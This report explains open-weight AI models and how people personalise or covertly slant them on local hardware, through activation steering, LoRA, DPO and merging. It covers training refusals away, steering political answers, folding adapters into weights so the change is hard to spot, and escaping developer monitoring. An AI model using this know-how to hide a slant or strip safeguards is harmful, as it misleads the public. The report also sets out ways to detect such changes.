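# Open-weight AI models that users can modify: personalisation and the covert shaping of public opinion

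## What open-weight models are and who can change them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run on their own hardware and change. The best known are language models, which write text in reply to text. Companies in China, the United States and France now publish open-weight models that are only months behind the best commercial systems. People adapt them to write in a personal style or to reflect the values of a community. An organisation can also give a model a hidden political slant, or run a propaganda campaign on machines that no AI company can monitor. How far this threatens public opinion depends partly on who is technically able to run and alter these models.

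### Weights, and what running a model involves

The G7 digital ministers (2026) define weights as "the learned numerical parameters of an AI model produced through training". In training, a program predicts the next piece of a text billions of times and adjusts these numbers slightly after each error. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on the release of advanced models, the weights determine how a model prioritises different aspects of its input.

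Running the finished model is mostly multiplication. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies those lists by the weights, layer by layer, until it has a score for every token that could come next. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's political slant is stored in the same weights as its grammar, so the file has no separate entry for political opinions that a user could check. Suppose a text ends "A higher minimum wage would", and the two most likely next words are "help" and "hurt". In the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, the odds between two words equal *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so equal scores give even odds. If someone changes the weights so that "help" scores one point higher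 than "hurt", it becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

With a hosted model, the provider keeps this file on its own servers. Users reach the model through a website, or through a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log, filter or refuse it, or close the account that sent it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, is available only this way.

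Companies can also host open-weight models. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon offers its Ergo model through its own cloud service, and that customers can instead download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Ergo is open-weight because the weights can be downloaded, so a customer who dislikes Amazon's rules can stop using the service and keep the model.

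People use the term "open source" loosely, but it requires more than a downloadable file. The G7 ministers proposed four labels. "Weights Available AI" includes the weights and the code to run the model, free of charge, but its licence restricts use, for instance by purpose or country. "Open Weights AI" includes the same components under a licence without such restrictions. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, although the developer may instead provide a detailed description of any data it cannot lawfully or technically share. The top label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the developer to share all the training data.

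Few models reach the upper two levels of openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the established open-source definition requires. Releasing everything is possible, since a Swiss public consortium published its model's weights, data and training code together. The analyst firm RedMonk found that half of the 40 downloadable models it reviewed had licences with restrictions. RedMonk also asked whether a definition that no major competitive model satisfies still matters.

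Access to the training data matters for public opinion because people can search the data for the origin of a slant. If they have only the weights, they must infer the slant from the model's behaviour or internal workings. In this report, "open-weight" covers every model with published weights, whatever its licence and whether or not its data and code are public.

### Who can run one

Memory is the main obstacle, because a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to answer at a usable speed. The space they need in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits per parameter, which developers commonly use, a small model of 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits leaves only sixteen possible values and usually loses some quality, but it shrinks the file to about 4 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

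The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are much larger. They are Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and Ergo from Amazon. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
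| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

These figures cover only the weights, and a long conversation needs further memory. The design of the large models does little to reduce the memory needed. K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Large 4 about 49 billion. This saves computation, but the other parameters must stay readily accessible because the next token may need them.

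Downloading is easy by comparison. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main public library of model files, lists two short commands, one to install a serving program and one to fetch and start the model. But a model that can be downloaded is far from one that can be run locally, as 问舟 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology site IThome, pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A single machine with a consumer graphics card, the reporter wrote, has practically no chance of running K3.1 Pro. A server with eight data-centre cards of 80 GB each has 640 GB, which is enough for Large 4 at 4 bits but less than half of what K3.1 Pro needs.

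Which models count as "locally runnable" therefore depends on who is running them. A person at home can run a model of a few billion parameters, or a few tens of billions with a good graphics card. A company, political party or government agency can buy a server for the largest models, or rent one by the hour. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best model that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index of model ability. The best model that fits on a whole server scored ten points below the top. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes a more generous estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the frontier by a year or less.

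### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), takes each major open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 points 93 days before. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

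This kind of lag grows by a day for every day without a new open-weight release. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier flagships, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

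Large 4's ranking is less clear. When Mistral released the weights in late October, it called the model the best open-weight one for coding, citing results that included 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Moonshot had already announced 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on the same test, but had not yet published the weights, and Mistral's chart showed the older Kimi K3 instead. Amazon (2026) later ran Large 4, K3.1 Pro and its own model, Ergo, on software tasks that it had kept out of training. Large 4 solved 39.4% of them, K3.1 Pro 58.6% and Ergo 65.4%. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, and its predecessor Opus 4.8 solved 40.8%, about the same as Large 4. Because Amazon chose the tasks, Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro should be treated with some caution. The choice of tasks is less likely to explain the gap between all three models and the best hosted ones.

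Private tests tend to show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with unpublished questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. On a broad index of tests, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

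Whether the lag is three months or ten probably matters less for persuasion than for programming. These tests lean heavily towards code, science and office tasks. Writing a letter to a newspaper or a comment under a video is much easier, and hosted models did both fluently well before 2026. A model that matches last year's best is likely to write well enough for someone trying to sway opinion.

### Developer, modifier, deployer and user

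Up to three parties handle a model before it reaches the user. The developer trains the model and releases it. Training is the expensive part. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. The modifier makes a derivative model by changing the released weights, typically through further training on a much smaller set of examples. The deployer offers a model or its output to other people, for instance as a chat window on a website or a stream of posts. The user reads the output or converses with the model.

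One party can fill several roles. A novelist who tunes a small model on old manuscripts and drafts with it at home is modifier, deployer and user at once. Moonshot modifies its own models, and its announcement on the Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The roles can also be split among people who don't know each other. A student in one country may tune a French company's model and upload the result under a nickname. A local news site in another country may then build that model into an "ask about the election" box, where a reader types in a question about rents. The reader knows the news site and may know the French company, but has almost certainly never heard of the student.

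*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a research agenda from August 2026, describes open-weight models as often the result of many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across borders, and treats this as a defining difficulty. People have already produced thousands of modified text models specifically to disable safeguards. Customers can often adapt hosted models too, but only on the provider's machines and within its rules.

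### What a developer gives up on release

The first thing a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the ability to see how people use it. A company that hosts a model and finds one account producing five hundred near-identical political comments can read the prompts and look for related accounts. The developer of an open-weight model receives no data from a copy running on someone else's server. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out a shared research agenda on AI safety, refers to "unique forms of unmonitorable misuse".

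The developer cannot see how a downloaded copy is used, and it cannot cut off the user by closing an account, because the copy doesn't need one. It can refuse someone access to its own hosted service but cannot switch off the copy on that person's disk. Filters that check requests or answers from outside the model are easy to remove, because the person running the model decides whether to use them.

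Once released, weights "cannot be recalled", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and anyone can modify and share them. If a developer discovers a slant and publishes a corrected version, every earlier copy and every derivative model keeps the slant until its owner replaces it.

Developers have some control over a model before they release it. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published Large 4's weights. It also trained the model to refuse malicious hacking requests, and measured a refusal rate of 96.6%. Users who modify a model can train such refusals away. Even an unmodified model offers little protection against propaganda, because a request for a hundred letters to the editor looks much like ordinary office work. A licence can forbid deceptive uses, but developers will struggle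 to enforce it if they cannot see how the model is being used.

Much of the traffic to open-weight models still passes through hosts' servers. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, had open weights in August 2026. Those hosts can monitor customers and turn them away, so oversight rests with the host instead of the developer and ends when the customer leaves. Someone who wants to hide their activity has a reason to move to private hardware, where researchers have the most trouble counting uses. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that few exist, though it doesn't suggest that there are many.

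### What can be covert

People who call an AI model a tool of covert influence may mean that it hides the speaker's identity, the speaker's aims, or the model's bias. A campaign can hide one of these and leave the others visible.

A property company could have a model write forty comments on a town's planning page, each under the name of an invented resident. Every comment openly asks the council to approve a car park, so readers know what the author wants, but they wrongly believe that residents wrote the comments.

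A soft-drink maker might offer a recipe chatbot under its own brand and instruct it to bring up the drawbacks of a sugar tax whenever the conversation turns to dessert. Users would know from the logo which company was behind the chatbot, but not that the company was using it to influence their views on the tax.

The slant of the model is the hardest of these to notice, because the person who passes it on may be honest. For example, a librarian might download a summarising model to prepare a neutral handout on an immigration bill, unaware that someone had earlier modified the model to put one side's arguments more forcefully. The librarian would then sign a slanted handout, and neither the librarian nor the people who picked it up would know.

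A newspaper columnist, by contrast, might tune a model on twenty years of columns and print under each piece that the model drafted it and that it argues the columnist's side. This model may well be more slanted than the librarian's, but its readers know whose views they are getting and can discount them, so this is open personalisation. A strong slant therefore doesn't prove covert influence. Neither does a hidden slant, because covert influence requires someone who is trying to change opinions, and a developer's choice of training text can slant a model without anyone intending it.

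The evidence for each kind of concealment is in a different place. The operator of the planning page holds the account records that link the invented residents. The chatbot's purpose is recorded in the drink maker's instructions and perhaps in its correspondence. The evidence about the librarian's model is in its weights, which anyone who has the file can test without asking permission.

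## How a model's style and values are changed on local hardware

Anyone who has a model's weights can change its answers by adding a paragraph of text to its prompt or by altering the weights themselves. Altering the weights usually requires more memory and more examples, and its effects are harder for a later recipient to inspect.

A user might want terse answers that give religious duty heavy weight in family questions. If this user asks whether to take a job abroad while their elderly father needs care, an unmodified model would typically reply with several paragraphs on career, money, care homes and the user's own wellbeing. The user would prefer two sentences that start from what a child owes a parent. Getting that answer requires changing both the model's style, so that it is brief, and its values, so that it gives duty more weight. Some methods are better at changing one than the other.

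### Standing instructions

A standing instruction, or system prompt, is text that the software places before every conversation. This user's might read: "Answer in at most two sentences. In family questions, give religious duty more weight than career or convenience." It takes a minute to write and needs almost no memory beyond what the model already uses.

The software turns the instruction into tokens and feeds them to the model before the question. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the list of numbers for the current one. The instruction therefore changes these lists, called activations, which in turn changes the scores of the possible next words. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured the change in activations by processing the same reply with and without an instruction and subtracting one set of activations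 from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

Models tend to follow instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, told seven models to play fictional characters and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. The models' answers gradually became more like those they gave with no instruction. This drift was greater when the user asked for practical things, such as recipes and travel plans, than when the user interviewed the character. The conversations all fitted within the models' input limits, so the instruction had not been cut off. One proposed explanation is that the instruction receives a smaller share of the model's attention as more text is added. Few people talk to a model for 100 rounds, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026)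 cites an earlier study that found significant drift within eight.

The model may follow a two-sentence limit for longer than an instruction to play a vampire, because the limit is simpler. It seems more likely to stop following the instruction about duty, which matters only when a family question comes up, perhaps an hour into a conversation about spreadsheets. The user can paste that instruction in again when the question arises.

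The weights stay as the developer released them, so someone who receives only the weights gets the original model. Some file formats store a default instruction alongside the weights, which a recipient can read. A visitor who uses the model through a website sees neither the weights nor the instruction.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the activations directly, without any added text. While the model writes, the software adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one or more layers:

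h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the model's list of numbers for one token at one layer, v is a list of the same length that represents the desired quality, and a sets the strength. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a local copy provides and a hosted model usually doesn't.

Researchers find v by comparing the model's activations on contrasting examples. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. For each behaviour, they wrote five instructions that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and combined each instruction with 20 questions. They ran the resulting 200 examples through the model, recorded the activations at layer 15, and subtracted the second group's average from the first group's.

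The user could do the same with 20 family questions, five duty-first instructions and five that put personal freedom first. Both groups are about families, so the shared topic mostly cancels out and v captures what differs. If the duty-first replies are also longer, v will capture length too and work against the user's wish for brevity. In a model of this size, v has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 KB. Computing v requires no training, so a machine that can run the model can usually steer it.

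The steering strength is hard to set. When Bas and Novak raised it, the wanted trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while the replies steadily lost coherence and relevance. Across all their trials, steered replies averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for replies produced with ordinary instructions. The steered averages probably include settings that a careful user would reject, and another AI model did the scoring, but the gap is large.

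Steering also works better for some qualities than others. It scored slightly higher than instructions on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) but much lower on recognisable social types, including religious people (67.1 to 88.7). Bas and Novak concluded that steering can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. The user might therefore get a graver, more dutiful tone without a reliable account of what a particular religion teaches about parents.

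Heyman and Vandeputte attribute part of steering's weakness to its constant strength. An instruction affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, so they trained a small function to choose the steering strength for each token. Their method did better than existing steering methods and compared well with instructions on two of their three benchmarks.

Researchers have also steered models towards values directly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) computes a separate vector for each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found that the steering methods that best reproduce this circle also strengthen the target value's neighbours and suppress its opposites. The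 closest match for this user is tradition, which includes commitment to religious custom and sits beside conformity and roughly opposite self-direction. A user who wanted advice about an elderly father could therefore end up with a model that also gives less weight to independence when a daughter asks about leaving home.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether the method works on politics. They first gave seven open-weight models the Political Compass Test, which scores responses to 62 statements on an economic and a social axis, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the prompt. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, and the lean tended to be strongest in English.

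They then steered one of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. The model has 1,024 attention heads, units that each mix information between tokens in their own way. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each head's output, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, and selected the 256 heads whose classifiers best distinguished the two kinds. For each of these heads, v was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text, scaled to a standard length.

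Steering moved the model's English answers in the intended direction under all 11 wordings. The vectors came only from English texts, yet they also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. In some of those languages the model often stopped giving usable answers. At the strength used for the main English result, steering towards liberal positions raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish, but only from 0 to 1.1 in Slovenian. The experiment shows that one person with a modest computer can shift a model's political answers in a language that person may not speak. It used a multiple-choice test, so it is much weaker evidence of whether a steered model would write a good political argument.

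Steering leaves the weight files unchanged. The vector is stored in a small separate file or in the program that runs the model, so someone who receives only the weights gets an unsteered model. Anyone who receives the whole program can find the vector and switch it off, but they can't tell what a list of 4,096 numbers does without trying it.

### Fine-tuning with an adapter

Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training it on examples that each pair a prompt with the desired reply. As in the original training, a program adjusts the weights, here to make the tokens of the desired reply more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and must store several extra numbers for each one while it runs, so it needs more memory than most home computers have.

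LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

W is one of the model's original matrices, or grids of weights. A and B are thin matrices that hold the trained numbers. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α is a fixed scaling number. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction to the 4,096 outgoing numbers. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect on the model's answers before training.

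*LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples. LoRA fell behind when the examples contained more information than the adapter could hold, and when the researchers applied it only to the attention parts of the model. A user's few hundred family questions contain far less information than an adapter can hold.

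NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors commonly used for this work, recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for an adapter and more than 1,000 for full fine-tuning. The user might write 300 questions about parents, marriage and children, each with a two-sentence answer. Memory depends mainly on the size of the model and on whether the fixed weights are rounded to 4 bits. Unsloth, a widely used fine-tuning tool, lists these minimum amounts of graphics memory:

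| Model size | Adapter with 4-bit weights | Adapter with 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.5 GB | 8 GB |
| 8 billion | 6 GB | 22 GB |
| 32 billion | 26 GB | 76 GB |
| 70 billion | 41 GB | 164 GB |
| 405 billion | 237 GB | 950 GB |

Real training runs often need more memory. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* reports 8.25 GB and 30.9 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, with the lower figure for the 4-bit version. A mid-range gaming card can still train that version, and NVIDIA sells a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory that could handle a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The trillion-parameter models still require a server.

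Reliable training times for home machines are scarce. CraftRigs, a hardware-buying site, says that training a 7-billion-parameter model on a few thousand examples takes under an hour on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. That is plausible, though the site earns money from readers who buy such cards. LoRA reduces training time less than it reduces memory use. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, puts LoRA's computation at about 67% of that needed for full fine-tuning. The calculation in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) explains why. Full fine-tuning needs three large multiplications per matrix at each step: one to produce the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers and one to calculate the changes to the weights. LoRA replaces only the last with a much smaller one.

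The main danger for the user is that training changes more of the model's answers than intended. If all 300 examples are terse answers about duty, the model may answer a question about car insurance in the same way. Narrow training material can even shift a model's politics on subjects the examples don't cover. Adding ordinary questions with ordinary answers helps limit the change to questions about families. Modification can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the modifier doesn't intend it.

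Users can share an adapter as a separate file. At rank 16, an adapter for all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model has roughly 44 million numbers and takes up about 90 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model. A recipient who has both files can run the model with and without the adapter and compare the answers. But the person who modified the model can also add B·A to the original weights, a standard step that *PLoRA* (2025) describes, and share only the resulting file. That file has the usual size and shape, and nothing in it marks it as modified.

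A recipient who also downloads the original model can subtract its weights from the modified model's. After LoRA at rank 16, the difference in each matrix has a rank of at most 16, which suggests how someone changed the model but not what they taught it. The modified weights alone may also contain clues to the method, since Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures.

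Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original can reveal the subject of its training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The study ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model and its original, and averaged the differences in activations over the first five tokens. An AI agent given the results was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general aim as agents that could only question the models. The user's 300 family answers would probably leave a similar trace. However, mixing general text into the training material removed most of the trace in the study, and people often do this to get a better model.

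### Preference training

Ordinary fine-tuning needs an example answer for each question, while preference training uses two replies, one preferred and one rejected. This is convenient for teaching values, because many people find it easier to choose between two pieces of advice than to write the ideal one. The user could have the model draft two replies about the job abroad and pick the one that takes the father's claim more seriously.

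The usual method on local hardware is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair, the training program tries to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ( β·log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − β·log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) )

The terms are easier to follow from the inside out:

- x is the question, y₊ the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one.
- π(y₊|x) is the probability that the model in training would give the preferred reply, and π₀(y₊|x) is the probability under a fixed copy of the starting model. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
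- The second logarithm measures the same change for the rejected reply. Subtracting it leaves the amount by which the preferred reply has gained on the rejected one.
- β, often about 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to that gain. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the starting model is enough to satisfy it.
- σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted chance that the user would choose the preferred reply. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that chance is small.

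*Suan* (2026) summarises where the formula comes from. An older approach first trains a separate model to score replies, then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. For any set of scores, the best possible language model multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Solving for the score gives β times the logarithm of the reply's probability ratio, plus a term that is the same for every reply to that question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices, the chance of choosing one reply over another is σ of the difference between their scores. The shared term cancels in the subtraction, which gives the expression above and removes the need for a scoring model.

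At the start of training both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training makes the preferred reply three times as likely and the rejected one a third as likely, the loss falls to 0.59. If instead the preferred reply becomes half as likely and the rejected one a hundredth as likely, the loss falls further, to 0.52, although the model is now less likely to give the answer the user wanted.

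Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes cases in which both replies become less probable and other replies, which the user never judged, become more probable. The user should therefore read new answers from the trained model rather than rely on a falling loss. Training for too long can also make results worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that this can start before the program has gone through all the pairs once.

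The model also learns unintended differences between the two replies in a pair. If the preferred reply is always the shorter one, the model can lower the loss by learning brevity instead of duty. The user therefore needs some pairs that match in length and differ in values, and others that match in values and differ in length. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* pairs replies that strongly express a Schwartz value with replies that don't, and trains an adapter on these pairs. Someone who wanted to sway opinion could instead prefer the replies that changed most readers' minds.

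DPO is often combined with LoRA, which keeps memory use close to that of training an ordinary adapter. The program can calculate π₀ by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model. Each example takes longer because the program has to process two replies, each with and without the adapter.

The finished file looks like the product of any other fine-tuning. The list of training pairs would be a recipient's clearest evidence of what the modifier intended, but it stays on the modifier's computer unless the modifier publishes it.

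### Merging models

A user can also combine models that other people have already tuned. Suppose one person has published a terse version of an 8-billion-parameter model, and another has trained the same original on religious advice. For each version, merging software subtracts the original weights W₀ to get a difference ΔW, then adds the differences back to the original:

W = W₀ + λ·(a₁·ΔW₁ + a₂·ΔW₂)

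The numbers a₁ and a₂ set how much of each version to include, and λ scales the whole change. A negative value subtracts a version's training. The method needs only the model files, without examples or further training. At 16 bits, the original and two versions take up about 48 GB. An ordinary processor can do the arithmetic. All the versions must descend from the same original, because otherwise the numbers at the same position in two files have unrelated roles.

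The differences can also interfere with each other. If brevity training raised a weight by 0.02 and religious training lowered it by 0.02, the merged model has the original weight and loses that part of both kinds of training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that merged models keep their parents' abilities most reliably when the parents are similar in size and their tasks are related. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an interference score that users can calculate before they merge, and which correctly predicted 12 of 14 outcomes.

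Merging random public derivatives of a model gives modest results. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested random combinations of 12 derivatives for each of four open-weight models on 16 general benchmarks. When they simply added together the derivatives' differences from the original model, mergers of two beat the original in only 49% of cases. Mergers of six or more always beat it, but even with all 12 the average gain was about one point. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model kept a value such as religious duty, so the user would have to test the merged model on family questions.

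Someone who receives the merged model gets one ordinary weight file. Many people who publish merged models name the parent models and their proportions, so a recipient can download the parents and repeat the merge. Without those details, the recipient can still calculate the total difference from the original model but would have to guess which public models went into it. The person who did the merging may not know much more, since a parent's model page may not describe the examples the parent was trained on.

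## What individuals and communities gain from a model of their own

Two people can want opposite things from the same chatbot. One may want short answers that put duty to a parent first, while a neighbour who left a strict family may want advice that puts independence first. A company that ships one set of defaults will disappoint at least one of them.

### The case for personalisation

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argued that companies already personalise their models to the tastes of the few paid workers who rate the replies. Five contractors supplied half of the ratings for one early system, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for another. Kirk and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

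*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews later evidence on who the raters were and which views models lean towards. Of the people who rated replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 89% had a university education and almost half were aged 25 to 34. Another study compared four models' answers with survey responses from Egypt and the United States. The models leaned towards American and Western views, even when prompted in the country's main language.

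A model adapted to its user could help someone who writes in a dialect or a second language, or who needs explanations in a different form because of a disability. It could also base its answers on the user's own customs. One early system answered the question "what does a wedding look like?" mainly with Western examples, which are little use to someone planning a wedding in Lahore.

Hosted services can do some of this, because they can store a user's instructions and remember past conversations. A local copy suits people who want lasting control over their model. Personalisation uses private material, such as questions about a father's illness, which can stay on the user's disk if the model runs locally. A downloaded file also stays as it was, whereas a provider can retrain or retire a hosted model, and carefully worded instructions may then stop working. The owner of a local copy can also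 inspect it, for instance by comparing its answers to the same question with and without an adapter. However, the local model is usually weaker, and the owner has to maintain it.

### How much preferences differ

The main historical record of these differences is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which Kirk and other researchers collected in late 2023. The 1,500 English-speaking participants came from 75 countries. Each filled in a survey and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then talked to models about whatever they liked, about their values, or about something controversial where they lived, and rated up to four competing replies to each opening question on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 68,371 ratings of 21 models, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

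PRISM is better evidence about individuals than about countries. The British and American samples had 300 people each and matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. That left 900 people for the 33 other country studies, or about 27 each. Participants also wrote their own questions, so they rarely judged the same replies. If people in one country gave lower ratings, they may have had different tastes or asked harder questions.

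People's stated preferences seem to last. When 530 participants returned two years later, 92% agreed that their original statement still described what they wanted, although many were using AI far more by then. A model trained on someone's wishes would therefore not go out of date quickly.

### Learning one person's preferences

The simplest method is a written profile of the user, which the software adds to the prompt. The user can write the profile, or another model can create it by summarising the user's past conversations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, points out that a summary loses detail and that prompts change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning. It recommends using prompts for immediate needs and training for stable preferences.

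Another option is to train one adapter per person on that person's texts or choices. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes this as effective but hard to scale, because every user needs a separate training run. This is a bigger problem for a company with a million customers than for one person with a graphics card. Home users face a different risk. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) warns that continued training on a narrow collection of texts, without general text mixed in, can weaken a model's other abilities, including following instructions.

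Phones can run small models but can't realistically train adapters for them. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training by using a second network that turns examples of a person's writing directly into an adapter. The developer trains this network once, on many people's data. The phone only has to run it, and the new user's examples never leave the device.

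The researchers tested the method on two small Google models, with users whose writing the network had not seen. The models wrote product reviews, Reddit posts and titles for academic papers in each person's style. The score measured how many words each text shared with what the person had written. In almost every set-up, the personal adapters scored higher than a single shared adapter for more than three quarters of users on reviews and posts. Titles were hard to personalise with any method. Shared words are a fair sign of a similar style, but the score doesn't measure whether the person would have liked the text.

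The network places a new person among people it has already seen, so it serves unusual people worst. Augenstein and colleagues expect that such users would benefit much only from training on their own data. This complicates the case for personalisation, since people with rare tastes have the most to gain from it.

The last method treats each person's taste as a mixture of shared ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, both score a reply *y* to a question *x* for person *i* in this way:

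rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁·φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂·φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼ·φⱼ(x, y)

Each φ is a scoring function that everyone shares, and each λ is the weight this person gives it. Suppose that φ₁ rewards brevity and φ₂ rewards attention to family duty. Reply A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for duty, and reply B scores the reverse. For someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A totals 1.4 and B totals 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula used in preference training, that person would choose A about 69% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would choose A about 23% of the time.

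The training program learns the shared functions and each person's weights from many people's choices between pairs of replies, so nobody has to name the functions in advance. For a new person, it keeps the functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights, which takes far fewer answers than building a scoring model from scratch. The software can then generate several replies and show the one with the highest personal score, without changing the language model's own weights.

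### How many examples a person must give

A few choices from one person help a lot if other people's data has already supplied the shared part. *P-GenRM* (2026) measured how often a scoring model correctly predicted which reply a person preferred. Accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice from that person, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth made no difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a program that asked each new person to choose between the two replies for which their preference was hardest to predict. Fifteen such questions worked better than 40 random ones. A separate scoring model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well.

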